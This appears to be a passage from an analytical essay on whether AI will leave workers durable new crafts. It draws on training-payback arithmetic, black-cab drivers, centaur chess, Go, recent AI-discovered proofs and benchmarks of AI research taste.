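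Susskind calls the longer trend "task encroachment", in which machines gradually, unpredictably but relentlessly take on more of the tasks that people do. He rejects the fixed distinctions that economists used to draw between human and machine work. An influential one from 2003 assigned routine tasks to machines and left people the non-routine tasks that depend on tacit knowledge. Another popular claim was that machines would struggle with anything requiring social intelligence. Machines that learn from examples have made the 2003 distinction useless as a forecast, and Susskind sees no reason to trust a new one.

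He is probably right that nobody can guarantee a particular ability will remain exclusively human. But task encroachment has no timetable, and someone deciding whether to learn a craft needs at least a rough one.

### How long a craft has to last

Suppose that a new task appears today and that machines will take it over in *A* years. A person needs *L* years to learn the task, and then *P* years of work before the extra pay has covered the cost of learning. Even for someone who starts at once, the training is worthwhile only if

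*A* > *L* + *P*

Ten thousand hours of practice, the common measure for a master carpenter, takes about five years at forty hours a week. The figures below are invented, and assume that a trainee gives up $15,000 a year in wages:

| Length of training | Total cost | Extra pay per year afterwards | Years to earn back the cost | Years the work must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $7,500 | $7,500 | 1 | 1.5 |
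| 2 years | $30,000 | $15,000 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 years | $75,000 | $25,000 | 3 | 8 |

If machines take over the work after three years, the five-year training attracts nobody, because trainees would lose the work before they finished learning it. Even if the work lasts six years, they get only one year of higher pay and end up $50,000 worse off. The six-month training is worthwhile in both cases.

People could keep finding new work and still have no new crafts. If every new task lasted about three years, they could keep moving between jobs that take months to learn, as power-loom weaving did at Lowell, but nobody would invest in the long practice that defines a craft. Amodei's concession about speed is therefore too generous to the optimists. People can catch up after a single burst of rapid change, but not if new tasks keep being automated faster than they can learn them.

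The formula treats each task separately, which is too pessimistic when skills carry over. A programmer who learned one language did not have to start again with the next, so the original training stayed useful through decades of changing tasks. AI might also shorten the training. Autor and Thompson cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI tools helped junior customer service agents master their job sooner. But transferable skills help workers only if machines do not acquire the underlying ability too, which is why the breadth of AI's abilities matters so much in Amodei's argument.

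Nobody knows *A* in advance, either. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models a planner who divides teaching time between a skill that AI replaces and another skill. If the planner ignores AI's effect on wages, students spend too much time on the first skill, and the error grows as AI improves. The model assumes that AI reduces the pay for the first skill by more than it helps to teach it, so the result depends on that assumption. Narayanan worries about the opposite error, that people who wrongly expect AI to replace them within a few years may stop building skills just when those skills would be most useful.

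### The reply that adoption is slow

A machine may be able to do a task for years before anyone relies on it. Narayanan divides the spread of AI into four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work. He expects the last stage to take decades, as it did with electricity, and says it has hardly begun even in software.

One obstacle is reliability. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, succeeds 70% of the time. If it always succeeds at the same tasks, a firm can give it those and keep the rest for people, but if it might fail at any task without warning, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The reliability measure covered consistency, resistance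 to small changes in the environment, whether the agent could tell that it had failed, and how much damage its failures did.

Translation is his most striking example of the gap between ability and employment. AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, partly because there is almost no limit to what people might want translated. But that stability does not show that the translators' craft has survived, because correcting a machine's draft may take less skill than translating from scratch.

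Slow adoption does not refute most of premise 2, because the premise is about what AI can do. Narayanan expects the obstacles to adoption to fall gradually over a couple of decades, even without better models. He challenges the step from premise 2 to the conclusion, where the pessimist assumes that machines will soon do whatever they can do. His findings on reliability do bear on the premise itself, since a machine that fails unpredictably cannot yet do the whole job.

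Amodei replies that slow adoption will "merely buy us time", and perhaps not much. He says businesses are adopting AI much faster than any earlier technology, and that new companies will either help the slow ones adopt it or put them out of business. But if the delay lets a craft last twenty years, five years of training is well worth it, and someone choosing a career today may not need a better guarantee than that.

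The reply is weaker for work that does not exist yet. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings for electricity once, not for every new electric motor. Similarly, a firm that has already reorganised around AI could give a new task to a machine straight away. Slow adoption may therefore protect today's occupations for decades but do much less for the ones that are supposed to replace them.

### A calculator, a satnav and a coding agent

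A machine can be superhuman and still leave people a craft if its ability is narrow and fixed. A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than any person, but it has done little harm to skilled accounting work. People wrote all its rules, and it learns nothing from being used in an accounts office. Buying a calculator did not make it easier for an office to replace a clerk who could resolve an unusual discrepancy.

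Satellite navigation is just as narrow, but it took over the expert part of a job. London's black-cab drivers must pass a test called the Knowledge, which takes years of study and covers 25,000 streets and their landmarks, according to The New York Times (2014). A satnav let drivers find their way without studying the map, and ride-hailing apps such as Uber could supply the customers. Frey, Berger and Chen, in a working paper from the Oxford Martin School (2017), compared American cities before and after Uber arrived. The number of self-employed drivers rose by almost 50%, and salaried drivers' pay fell by about 10% relative to cities without Uber. Those figures reflect the whole service, including its app and prices, so satellite navigation accounts for only part of them.

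In London, the number of private hire vehicles rose from 62,700 in 2015 to more than 97,000 ten years later, while the number of people qualifying as black-cab drivers fell by nearly 90% (South West Londoner). The job still existed, because driving still needed a person. But the Knowledge, the exam black-cab drivers must pass, no longer kept competitors out, so it was harder to earn enough to justify years of study. The decline may not be permanent. Transport for London made the process more accessible, and applications rose from 440 in 2022 to 742 in the first eleven months of 2025 (Transport for London, 2025). So far, the total number of black-cab drivers has continued to fall, reaching 15,978 in April 2026 (TaxiPoint, *London taxi driver numbers fall further despite rise in new applicants*, 2026).

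Automating driving took a separate technology from satellite navigation, and it arrived about two decades after satnavs became common in cars. *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that robotaxis began carrying passengers in London in September 2026, with a person still in the driver's seat. The law requires that person because the operator licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. Britain had opened a legal route for driverless taxis in May, but the service did not use it, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. Adoption can lag even when the law allows it, but a person who sits in the car in case something goes wrong practises little craft.

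A coding agent, which writes and tests programs with little supervision, at first looks more like the calculator. It speeds up only coding and debugging, which Narayanan estimates make up about a third of a software engineer's work. The agent mostly removes chores for senior engineers, whose pay Autor and Thompson expect to rise. They expect junior engineers' pay to fall, because writing basic code was the juniors' main expertise.

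But the comparison with the calculator fails when the engineers move to other work, because the model that writes the code can also read customers' complaints, draft a specification and suggest which fault to fix first. It may do these things badly at present, but its developers can collect the failures and train the next model on them, which nobody could do with a calculator or a satnav. Premise 2 is therefore much more plausible for the coding agent than for either older machine, although unreliability and the lack of clear feedback still limit the agent.

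Evaluating AI agents is also a promising candidate for a new craft in software. Whenever AI gains an ability, somebody has to find out how well it works in a law firm or a newsroom. Narayanan says this evaluation is becoming a separate specialty from building the agents, and he considers it very resistant to automation. On the invented figures above, it would have to stay that way for eight years to justify five years of training. But evaluators produce tests and judgements of machine performance, which AI developers need to train a machine to evaluate.

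## Whether the next craft could demand more than human minds can do

Anyone who evaluates an AI system has to follow what it does, and that becomes harder as the system improves. According to premise 3, the work that machines leave to people may become too hard for people to do. Nobody can test this directly, because the work does not exist yet. But a craft built on a machine would have to start from the machine's results, so it matters whether people can understand and use those results.

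### Four different limits

A subject can be "beyond" people in several ways, and most of them are less final than they sound.

Speed is one limit on what human minds can do. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems in mathematics on one night in October 2026. If each manuscript took a specialist a week to read, one person would need about fourteen years to read them all, but 722 specialists could finish in a week.

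Memory and breadth are another limit, since a proof can draw on more fields than any one person has learned. One example is the proof that computers can quickly test whether a number is prime. Fortnow, a computer scientist, writes in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that it relies on results from other subfields that he just has to accept. Co-authors from different fields can divide such a proof between them, but then perhaps none of them understands the whole.

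People also need time to reach the frontier of a field. Knowledge accumulates but every child starts with none of it, so each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the "burden of knowledge". People can respond by studying for longer or by specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists have to work in teams. Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) found both responses, and larger teams, among American inventors, who were getting older at their first patent and switching fields less often. His *Age and Great Invention* (2010) found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their famous work rose by about six years during the twentieth century, because they started later and did not stay productive for longer to make up for it.

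Longer training makes a craft a worse investment, but training can get shorter when somebody finds a simpler way to explain old results. In 1700 only a few mathematicians in Europe could use calculus, and now seventeen-year-olds learn it at school.

A craft's demands for speed, breadth and long training slow people down, but an idea that no human could grasp, even with unlimited time and help, would stop them altogether.

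### Whether some ideas are closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks there are probably ideas that human minds cannot grasp. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and McGinn sees no reason why human brains, which also evolved, should be free of such limits. His main example is consciousness. People can observe their experiences only through introspection and neurons only by examining brains. McGinn argues that neither method can give them the concept that would connect the two, although the connection might seem simple to a different kind of mind.

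The physicist David Deutsch (2011) argues the opposite in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He starts from the result that even a simple general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that a more powerful one can. A person with enough paper can do the same. Deutsch adds that people can invent new concepts and criticise their own explanations, so they are not stuck with the ideas evolution gave them. If so, a superior mind could differ from a human one only in speed and memory, both of which people can extend with machines. Deutsch concludes that people can come to understand anything that anyone can explain.

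Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from carrying out a computation to understanding it. When Fortnow started graduate school in 1985, his adviser gave him the manuscript of a difficult new proof. He worked on it for many hours until he felt he had checked every step, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it. Deutsch could reply that Fortnow did eventually understand it, but his argument puts no limit on how long understanding might take. By that argument, a theory that takes four hundred years to learn is still within human reach, though it would be useless to anyone planning a career.

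A different problem for McGinn's argument is that nobody can tell a subject closed to human minds from one that is merely very hard, since both produce a long run of failures. Even if people can never explain consciousness, it doesn't follow that any job depends on explaining it. For premise 3, what people can learn to use within a working life matters more than what they could grasp in principle.

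Narayanan is optimistic that human minds can meet the demands of the next craft. In the keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, he argues that learning and tools, rather than biology, limit people's performance in the vast majority of tasks. A time traveller from the ancient world would find people today superintelligent, though their brains are no better than the traveller's own. AI is one more tool, so Narayanan expects a race between people who use AI and AI that acts alone, and he thinks people can win it. Some tasks also have limits that apply to machines. Nobody will ever forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, for example, because small errors grow too quickly. Narayanan thinks people are already close to such limits in a surprising number of tasks, which would prevent machines from far outperforming them there.

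The time traveller shows that biology has not been the main obstacle so far. It may still become one, as it already has in chess. Players have been able to study with superhuman programs for about two decades, yet the highest rating any human has reached is 2882, while the best programs have ratings above 3500. These ratings come from separate lists, so the comparison is rough. Study has made players better, but it can't enable them to examine millions of positions a second.

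### Chiang's interpreters

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined a world in which people have lost that race. His one-page story in *Nature* is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that last received original research 25 years ago. "Metahumans", whose brains were altered by gene therapy before birth, now do all the new science and share it through a direct neural link that ordinary brains cannot use. The translations puzzle even the most brilliant humans. Some human scientists have left the field. The rest practise hermeneutics, the story's term for interpreting metahuman work. They decipher old publications, take devices apart to learn the physics behind them, and try to make sense of the neutrinos coming from a giant collider under the Gobi Desert.

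These scientists can no longer discover anything first, but they seem to have a craft. Deciphering a metahuman paper presumably takes long practice, and some readings are better than others. Experiments can show which ones are better. In the story, recent experiments have confirmed one decipherment of decade-old papers. The editorial also argues that people may notice uses for metahuman science that its inventors overlook because they don't share human concerns. Its example is a therapy that would let adults upgrade their minds gradually to the metahuman level.

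The story's economy is so abundant that people and metahumans do not compete, and the story leaves out who funds the interpreters. It also leaves unclear whether the humans are unable to grasp metahuman ideas or only lack the link that carries them.

4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020) calls Chiang's picture of science "oddly familiar", and Narayanan expects something like it to become a real occupation. He predicts new tools and specialised roles for recovering human understanding from AI's solutions, because he sees understanding as much of the purpose of science. Whether people could do this job depends on how much they can learn from a machine that is better than they are, and the longest record of such learning comes from board games.

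### What people learned from chess and Go programs

After his defeat by Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. People later called a human and computer playing together a "centaur". In a 1998 match of this kind in León, Spain, Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Both players' computers calculated tactics almost perfectly, which took away one of Kasparov's main advantages.

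Other skills became valuable instead. Two American amateurs won the 2005 online tournament with ratings of 1685 and 1398, below the 2500 a grandmaster needs. They used three computers and beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their success to a better process, because they were good at directing the computers to look deeply into the right positions. Hydra, a chess supercomputer that played alone, did worse than strong players with ordinary laptops.

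This skill was useful only while the programs made mistakes a person could catch. By 2017, programs playing alone were winning tournaments of this kind, and in December of that year AlphaZero appeared. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days to think about a move, nearly all top games now end in draws. Centaur chess lasted about nineteen years. On the invented figures used earlier, that would easily justify five years of training, if anyone had been willing to pay for the skill. When it ended, the people on the teams had no higher skill to move up to.

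Go players learned more from their machines. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman program simulated 58 billion game positions to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. The quality of play had changed little for more than sixty years but rose soon after AlphaGo's victory. Professionals also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and such moves became associated with better play.

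*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI program to judge Go players' moves, so a player who copies AI will score well. It found that the improvement was greatest early in the game, where memorised moves help most, and was greater among younger players. Some of the gain is probably memorisation, but the opening is also where Go players have always been least certain what a good move is.

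People have even beaten a superhuman program using a method found by another program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The search revealed that KataGo misjudges certain groups of stones that form a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, would not have found this weakness unaided, but learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play.

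Chess provides the most direct test of whether people can learn a machine's own ideas. AlphaZero was trained without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the moves it chose from worse ones it had considered. They kept the patterns that were absent from human play and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Each represented a concept that was probably new to people.

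Four world-class grandmasters then took a test in three rounds. They first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they saw what AlphaZero would have played in those positions, with no explanation in words. Finally they chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the last round than in the first:

| | First round | Last round |
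|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster 1 | 0% | 42% |
| Grandmaster 2 | 33% | 58% |
| Grandmaster 3 | 25% | 42% |
| Grandmaster 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each round had only about a dozen positions, so the smallest gain was about one more correct answer. There was no control group to show how much players improve just by warming up. The researchers had also discarded any concept that the weaker program could not learn. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn some superhuman ideas, but it can't show what proportion they could learn.

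### How people absorbed machine-made mathematics

Mathematics is a better test than games because mathematicians usually want to know why something is true, not just that it is. It also separates three abilities that are easy to confuse: following a result, which means understanding it well enough to explain it; improving it by making it simpler, stronger or more useful; and finding it before anyone else does.

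In October 2026 two computer scientists published an algorithm that Anthropic's AI model Claude had found. It solves 3SUM, the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list of *n* numbers add up to zero. The method students learn takes about *n*² steps, and after decades of trying, many researchers had come to assume no method could take substantially fewer. The new one takes about *n* to the power 1.9992. It also speeds up the search for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, reducing the exponent from 3 to 2.9995.

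Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) state in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* that Claude discovered the algorithm. They then worked to understand it, simplified and strengthened it, derived further consequences and made it readable. They had previously tried similar approaches, using other algebraic identities, and failed.

Nine days later, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, gave a simpler argument that yields a smaller speed-up. It depends on a piece of algebra that a secondary-school pupil can check:

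(*a* + *p*)(*y* + *q*) + (*b* − *p*)*y* = (*a* + *b*)*y* + *aq* + *pq*

The algorithm has to calculate many sums of the form *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂. To get one, it uses the identity three times with the same *a* and *b*, choosing the other values so that the third *p* is zero and the three *q*s add up to zero. Adding the three equations cancels the *aq* terms, and subtracting (*a* + *b*) times the sum of the three *y*s then leaves *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂. This takes seven multiplications instead of two, but six of them can be shared with other sums. The more sums share them, the closer the average comes to one multiplication per sum.

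The trick comes from a 1981 paper by the mathematician Arnold Schönhage. It is easy to follow, but researchers had 45 years to use it this way, so this use was evidently hard to find. Karingula and Lovett improved the result with the help of a swarm of AI agents, which explored possible simplifications while the two of them directed the work and judged the arguments.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis went through the same process even faster. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. Trying every choice can take 2 to the power *n* attempts. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2 to the power *cn* steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had found a method whose running time eventually grows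 more slowly than that, however small *c* is. By 28 October, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommended a proof by Ryan O'Donnell as the place to start, and Shiva Kintali had posted another. Both men chose simplicity over the best result.

Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed with an 18-page elementary proof within about a month. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) quotes them as saying that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own, but that ChatGPT was "invaluable" in exploring definitions and approaches. Understanding had also spread beyond specialists by then. Siggy, a blogger whose doctorate is in physics, had published a rough outline of the argument in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

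People also worked out whether the result is useful in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the choices made in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a problem must be before the algorithm uses a better method than trying every possibility. For the version that achieves the paper's main result, the problem must have at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. OpenAI's paper does not give this number. It doesn't affect the proof, but anyone hoping to use the algorithm would need to know it.

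The third case is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much of its input a quantum computer can avoid reading. A research system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that human experts have read and understood the proof. The software Lean had already checked the logic, so the experts could concentrate on why the proof works.

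Other results have been harder to understand. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a separate refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, appeared with the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is longer and stranger. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced it on 20 November and gave Claude more credit than himself. Singal, a journalist, calls the proof "very long and complex and alien-seeming" in *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026), written less than two weeks after the announcement. That description is weak evidence of how specialists will see the proof in a few years.

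Mathematicians have also met proofs by other people that they could not follow. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result in his field, even after hearing talks by the people who proved it. Irit Dinur later found a simpler proof. Terence Tao has started doing similar work on recent results. Gasarch (2026) mentions in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* that in August Tao published a "digestion" of the proof of Sendov's conjecture, a statement about polynomials that Tao had previously proved only for high degrees.

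### Which of these abilities a craft needs

Most crafts have never required people to discover anything. Cabinet-makers did not each invent the dovetail joint, and surgeons mostly perform operations that somebody else devised. Workers do have to understand what others discovered, but that is not enough for a craft, in which the worker's judgement shapes the result. Someone who reads and understands a proof does not change it. A craft built on machine results therefore needs people who can improve those results, or at least adapt them to a purpose.

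Chess players can follow many of a program's ideas and play better as a result, but they can no longer improve its moves, because the only measure of a move is whether it helps to win. There are more ways to improve a proof, such as shortening it, extending it to more cases or making it understandable to a different group of readers. O'Donnell, Lovett and Szeider each found something useful to add within weeks of a superhuman result. So far this is evidence against the strong form of premise 3, in which nobody can do the remaining work.

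The weaker form, in which very few people can practise the next craft, looks more plausible. Nearly everyone who improved these results was already an established researcher with the long training that Jones describes. They resemble the accounting clerks who were expert enough to keep their jobs after software took over the filing. A craft that only a few hundred people in the world can practise is not much better for most workers than no craft at all.

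AI may also learn to make the improvements by itself. Fortnow already thinks that Claude writes up proofs better than the unreleased OpenAI model that found so many of them. If AI does learn this, mathematicians in 2026 may be like the centaur chess teams of 2005, still adding something to the machine's work, but only for a time. Unlike in chess, people would still judge whether a simplified proof is easier to understand, because they are its readers, but they could do that without being able to write the proof themselves.

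The problems AI has not solved are the closest thing in mathematics to the work premise 3 describes. OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received before the October release. People had not solved the rest either, but that doesn't show they can't, since every open problem is one that people have so far failed to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow says he still believes that P versus NP, the most famous open question in his field, needs new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own. He also says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from being able to fill in the details of his proofs, and within five years it was finding proofs itself.

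Universities have begun to consider what to reward when a theorem is weaker evidence of its author's ability. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends a proposal from a group of theoretical computer scientists for hiring in their field. Departments would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly, for example with a blackboard talk.

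## Choosing problems as the human part of the work

If AI can prove theorems, mathematicians might still decide which theorems are worth proving. Choosing problems is half of the argument that people can move up to higher-level work. People who make this argument often call the skill "taste", but they use the word for several abilities, and AI is already good at some of them.

### What people mean by taste

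Research has four parts: choosing a question, choosing experiments that could answer it, carrying them out, and judging what the results show. The programmer who traced the double charge did all four. She decided the complaint was worth pursuing, thought of a way to reproduce the fault, tried it, and drew a conclusion when the attempt failed.

*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides research taste into strategic taste, which is the choice of question, and tactical taste, which is mostly the choice of experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as everything except carrying out the experiments, but they measure only the choice of experiments and the judging of results.

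Companies also use "taste" to mean polish, which is part of carrying out the work rather than choosing problems. When Anthropic described its model Opus 4.7 as "more tasteful" in April 2026, a spokesperson explained that its output was closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great work, according to Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026).

Only strategic taste is problem selection. A model could be excellent at the other kinds and still have no idea what is worth doing.

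### Why better tools might make choosing more valuable

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) give an economic argument for the reply. They distinguish three abilities. Implementation skill is the ability to carry out an improvement. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice that an improvement is possible. Payoff judgment is knowing what to do with a result, as when a doctor chooses a treatment after making a diagnosis.

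In the simplest version of their model, a worker improves a product one step at a time. At each step she notices a further improvement with probability *γ*, and she stops when she fails to notice one. If each improvement has a net value of *M*, the expected value of her work is

*V* = *γM* / (1 − *γ*)

Suppose one designer notices the next improvement half the time, another notices it nine times out of ten, and each stops after the first miss. On average, the first makes one improvement and the second makes nine. If better software raises the net value of each improvement from $100 to $200, the first designer gains an average of $100 and the second gains $900.

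Differences in implementation skill, by contrast, matter less with the tool, because it does much of the implementation for everyone, which helps weak workers more than strong ones. If workers differ enough in this skill, a mediocre tool reduces inequality between them. As the tool improves, differences in opportunity judgment start to dominate and inequality rises again.

Agrawal and colleagues cite one experiment that fits this pattern. Roldán-Monés gave an AI tool to students in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters made their arguments clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. These results match the model's prediction if clarity depends on implementation and the other three depend on judgement, but the experiment did not measure the two abilities separately.

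The economists acknowledge in a footnote that their result for opportunity judgment assumes the tool does not change *γ*. That assumption is reasonable for drawing software, which does not propose new products, but much less so for a model that can read a month of customers' complaints and list twenty things to fix. If such a model raised the first designer's chance of noticing an improvement to nine in ten and left the second's unchanged, each would make nine improvements, and the second designer would no longer have an advantage.

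In *Genius on Demand* (2025), the same economists consider what happens when AI can also create new knowledge. In their model, routine workers apply existing knowledge, with some uncertainty, while "geniuses" find new answers, which is harder the further those answers are from what is already known. While geniuses are scarce, they should mostly work at the edges of a field instead of filling gaps between known answers. Once AI geniuses arrive, human geniuses specialise in the questions furthest from existing knowledge. Routine workers may eventually lose all their work if AI becomes nearly as efficient as a human genius.

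Experts move outwards in this model because they compare best with AI on the most distant questions. If AI coped with distance as well as people do, they would have no reason to move. The model also covers who answers questions but not who chooses them. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) describes a planner who sends each piece of work to a person or a machine. An expert at the edge of a field could therefore spend a whole career on questions that somebody else picked.

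### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

TasteVal is the most direct test so far of whether AI can choose experiments as well as experts. Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, including selecting training data, fine-tuning existing models and making a model resist malicious prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that AI developers cannot train on them, but published one they had decided not to use. In it, the researcher has about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and must select 500 million to train a small language model. The pool contains 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, and each language counts equally towards the score. The researcher has to decide how to recognise junk, how much of each language to include, and how often to repeat the Zulu pages.

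To separate taste from coding skill, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two AI systems. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second model, the same one in every attempt, writes the code, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the results. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of processor time.

They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same limits and coding model, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the machines.

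The main measure compares how much processor time a model and the best expert need to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, so this average covers the other seven. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, while the experts' cost $9,123 including their pay. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

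The models' final results have improved much more slowly. The best AI's final score relative to the expert's, regardless of how much processor time it used, has doubled steadily every 14.6 months. Much of the recent acceleration therefore comes from models reaching a good result sooner.

Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

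Jaffe and Sherburn then looked for original ideas. They had an AI model compare 540 of the machines' submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a truly new component. About 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts contained none either. The experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. A short project on one processor may be a poor setting for invention, so the test provides little evidence about the distant questions on which *Genius on Demand* predicts people will do best.

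### The questions that TasteVal supplied

Each TasteVal task gave participants, human or machine, a question and a way to score the answer. Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not measure problem selection, so their forecasts of AI progress have to assume that the unmeasured parts of taste improve at the same rate as the parts they measured. *rTaste* (2026) points out that other tests of research agents also supply the problem, and instead has its agents read a paper and choose what to test next.

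Anthropic's similarly named benchmark, TASTE, comes closer to testing the choice of research question. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers judged which were better. The benchmark has 92 of these comparisons, and Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with the verdicts 77% of the time.

Models did worse than researchers on this test. But according to a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, the researchers agreed with one another more often than chance only after they had talked and revised their judgements, which the models had no opportunity to do. Jaffe and Sherburn note another limitation: *TASTE* scores models against experts' preferences, not against how the projects turned out. The results are evidence that AI does not yet share experts' preferences, but they cannot establish that the projects experts preferred would have taught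 anyone more.

### Whether creativity is safe because nobody can check it

In the July 2026 keynote that AI as Normal Technology published, Narayanan gives a reason AI might remain weak at original thinking. AI is much better at tasks whose results people can verify, and he calls creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task". Researchers do not understand human creativity well enough to design a clear test for it, so developers have little to train against.

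Narayanan also suggests how human thinking might differ. People seem to build complicated ideas from a few very reusable concepts, perhaps because their working memory is too small for anything less efficient. They also improve these concepts while working on a problem, which would explain why it helps to sleep on it. He says that current AI systems cannot do this and seem nowhere close to "Eureka moments" in which someone connects two apparently unrelated fields. He stresses that his explanations are only hypotheses.

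The proofs of autumn 2026 make the claim about Eureka moments hard to defend. The 3SUM result, in its simplified form, depends on an old algebraic trick that nobody had thought to use on that problem. Finding it didn't require a test of creativity, because training that rewards correct proofs also rewards whatever ideas lead to them, however strange. Narayanan's argument therefore applies only to creative work whose final product is also hard to check.

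A side experiment in TasteVal gives some idea of how much an unclear goal hurts AI. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, and the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress:

| | Multiplier with the scoring method | Multiplier without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Both models did about half as well or worse, as Narayanan would expect, although with only four tasks the drops could be due to chance. But the newer model was more than nine times as efficient as the older one, compared with eight times before, so the results give no sign that AI improves more slowly when the goal is unclear. The experts had the scoring method, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have coped better without it.

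Whether a question was well chosen is harder to check than any of this, but within ten or twenty years it has usually either led to further work or been forgotten. Some tests already compare AI-generated ideas with papers that later became influential. Influence is a poor measure of importance, because fashionable work can be influential too. But a scientist sees how perhaps a few dozen of their own choices turn out in a career, whereas a model can learn from the choices of a whole profession. Slow feedback will probably delay AI's progress in choosing problems, but it does not prevent AI from learning the skill.

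### Su's comparison with prompt engineering

In *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, Su (2026) expects taste to become obsolete like "prompt engineering", the skill of wording requests so that an AI model produces something useful. Two years earlier, journalists had called prompt engineering a durable profession of the future, but models then became good enough that careful wording was no longer necessary. On the invented figures above, a skill that lasts two years justifies six months of training but not two years.

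Su argues that the word "taste" often has no fixed content. Some people use it for whatever AI cannot do yet, so its meaning changes with every new model. Others use it for a special human quality that machines could never have, without saying why. The remaining meaning is the ability to tell what the public will love, and Su's example is Steve Jobs. Su accepts that people with this ability will become more valuable, but thinks that almost nobody has it and that most product managers who believe they are like Jobs are wrong.

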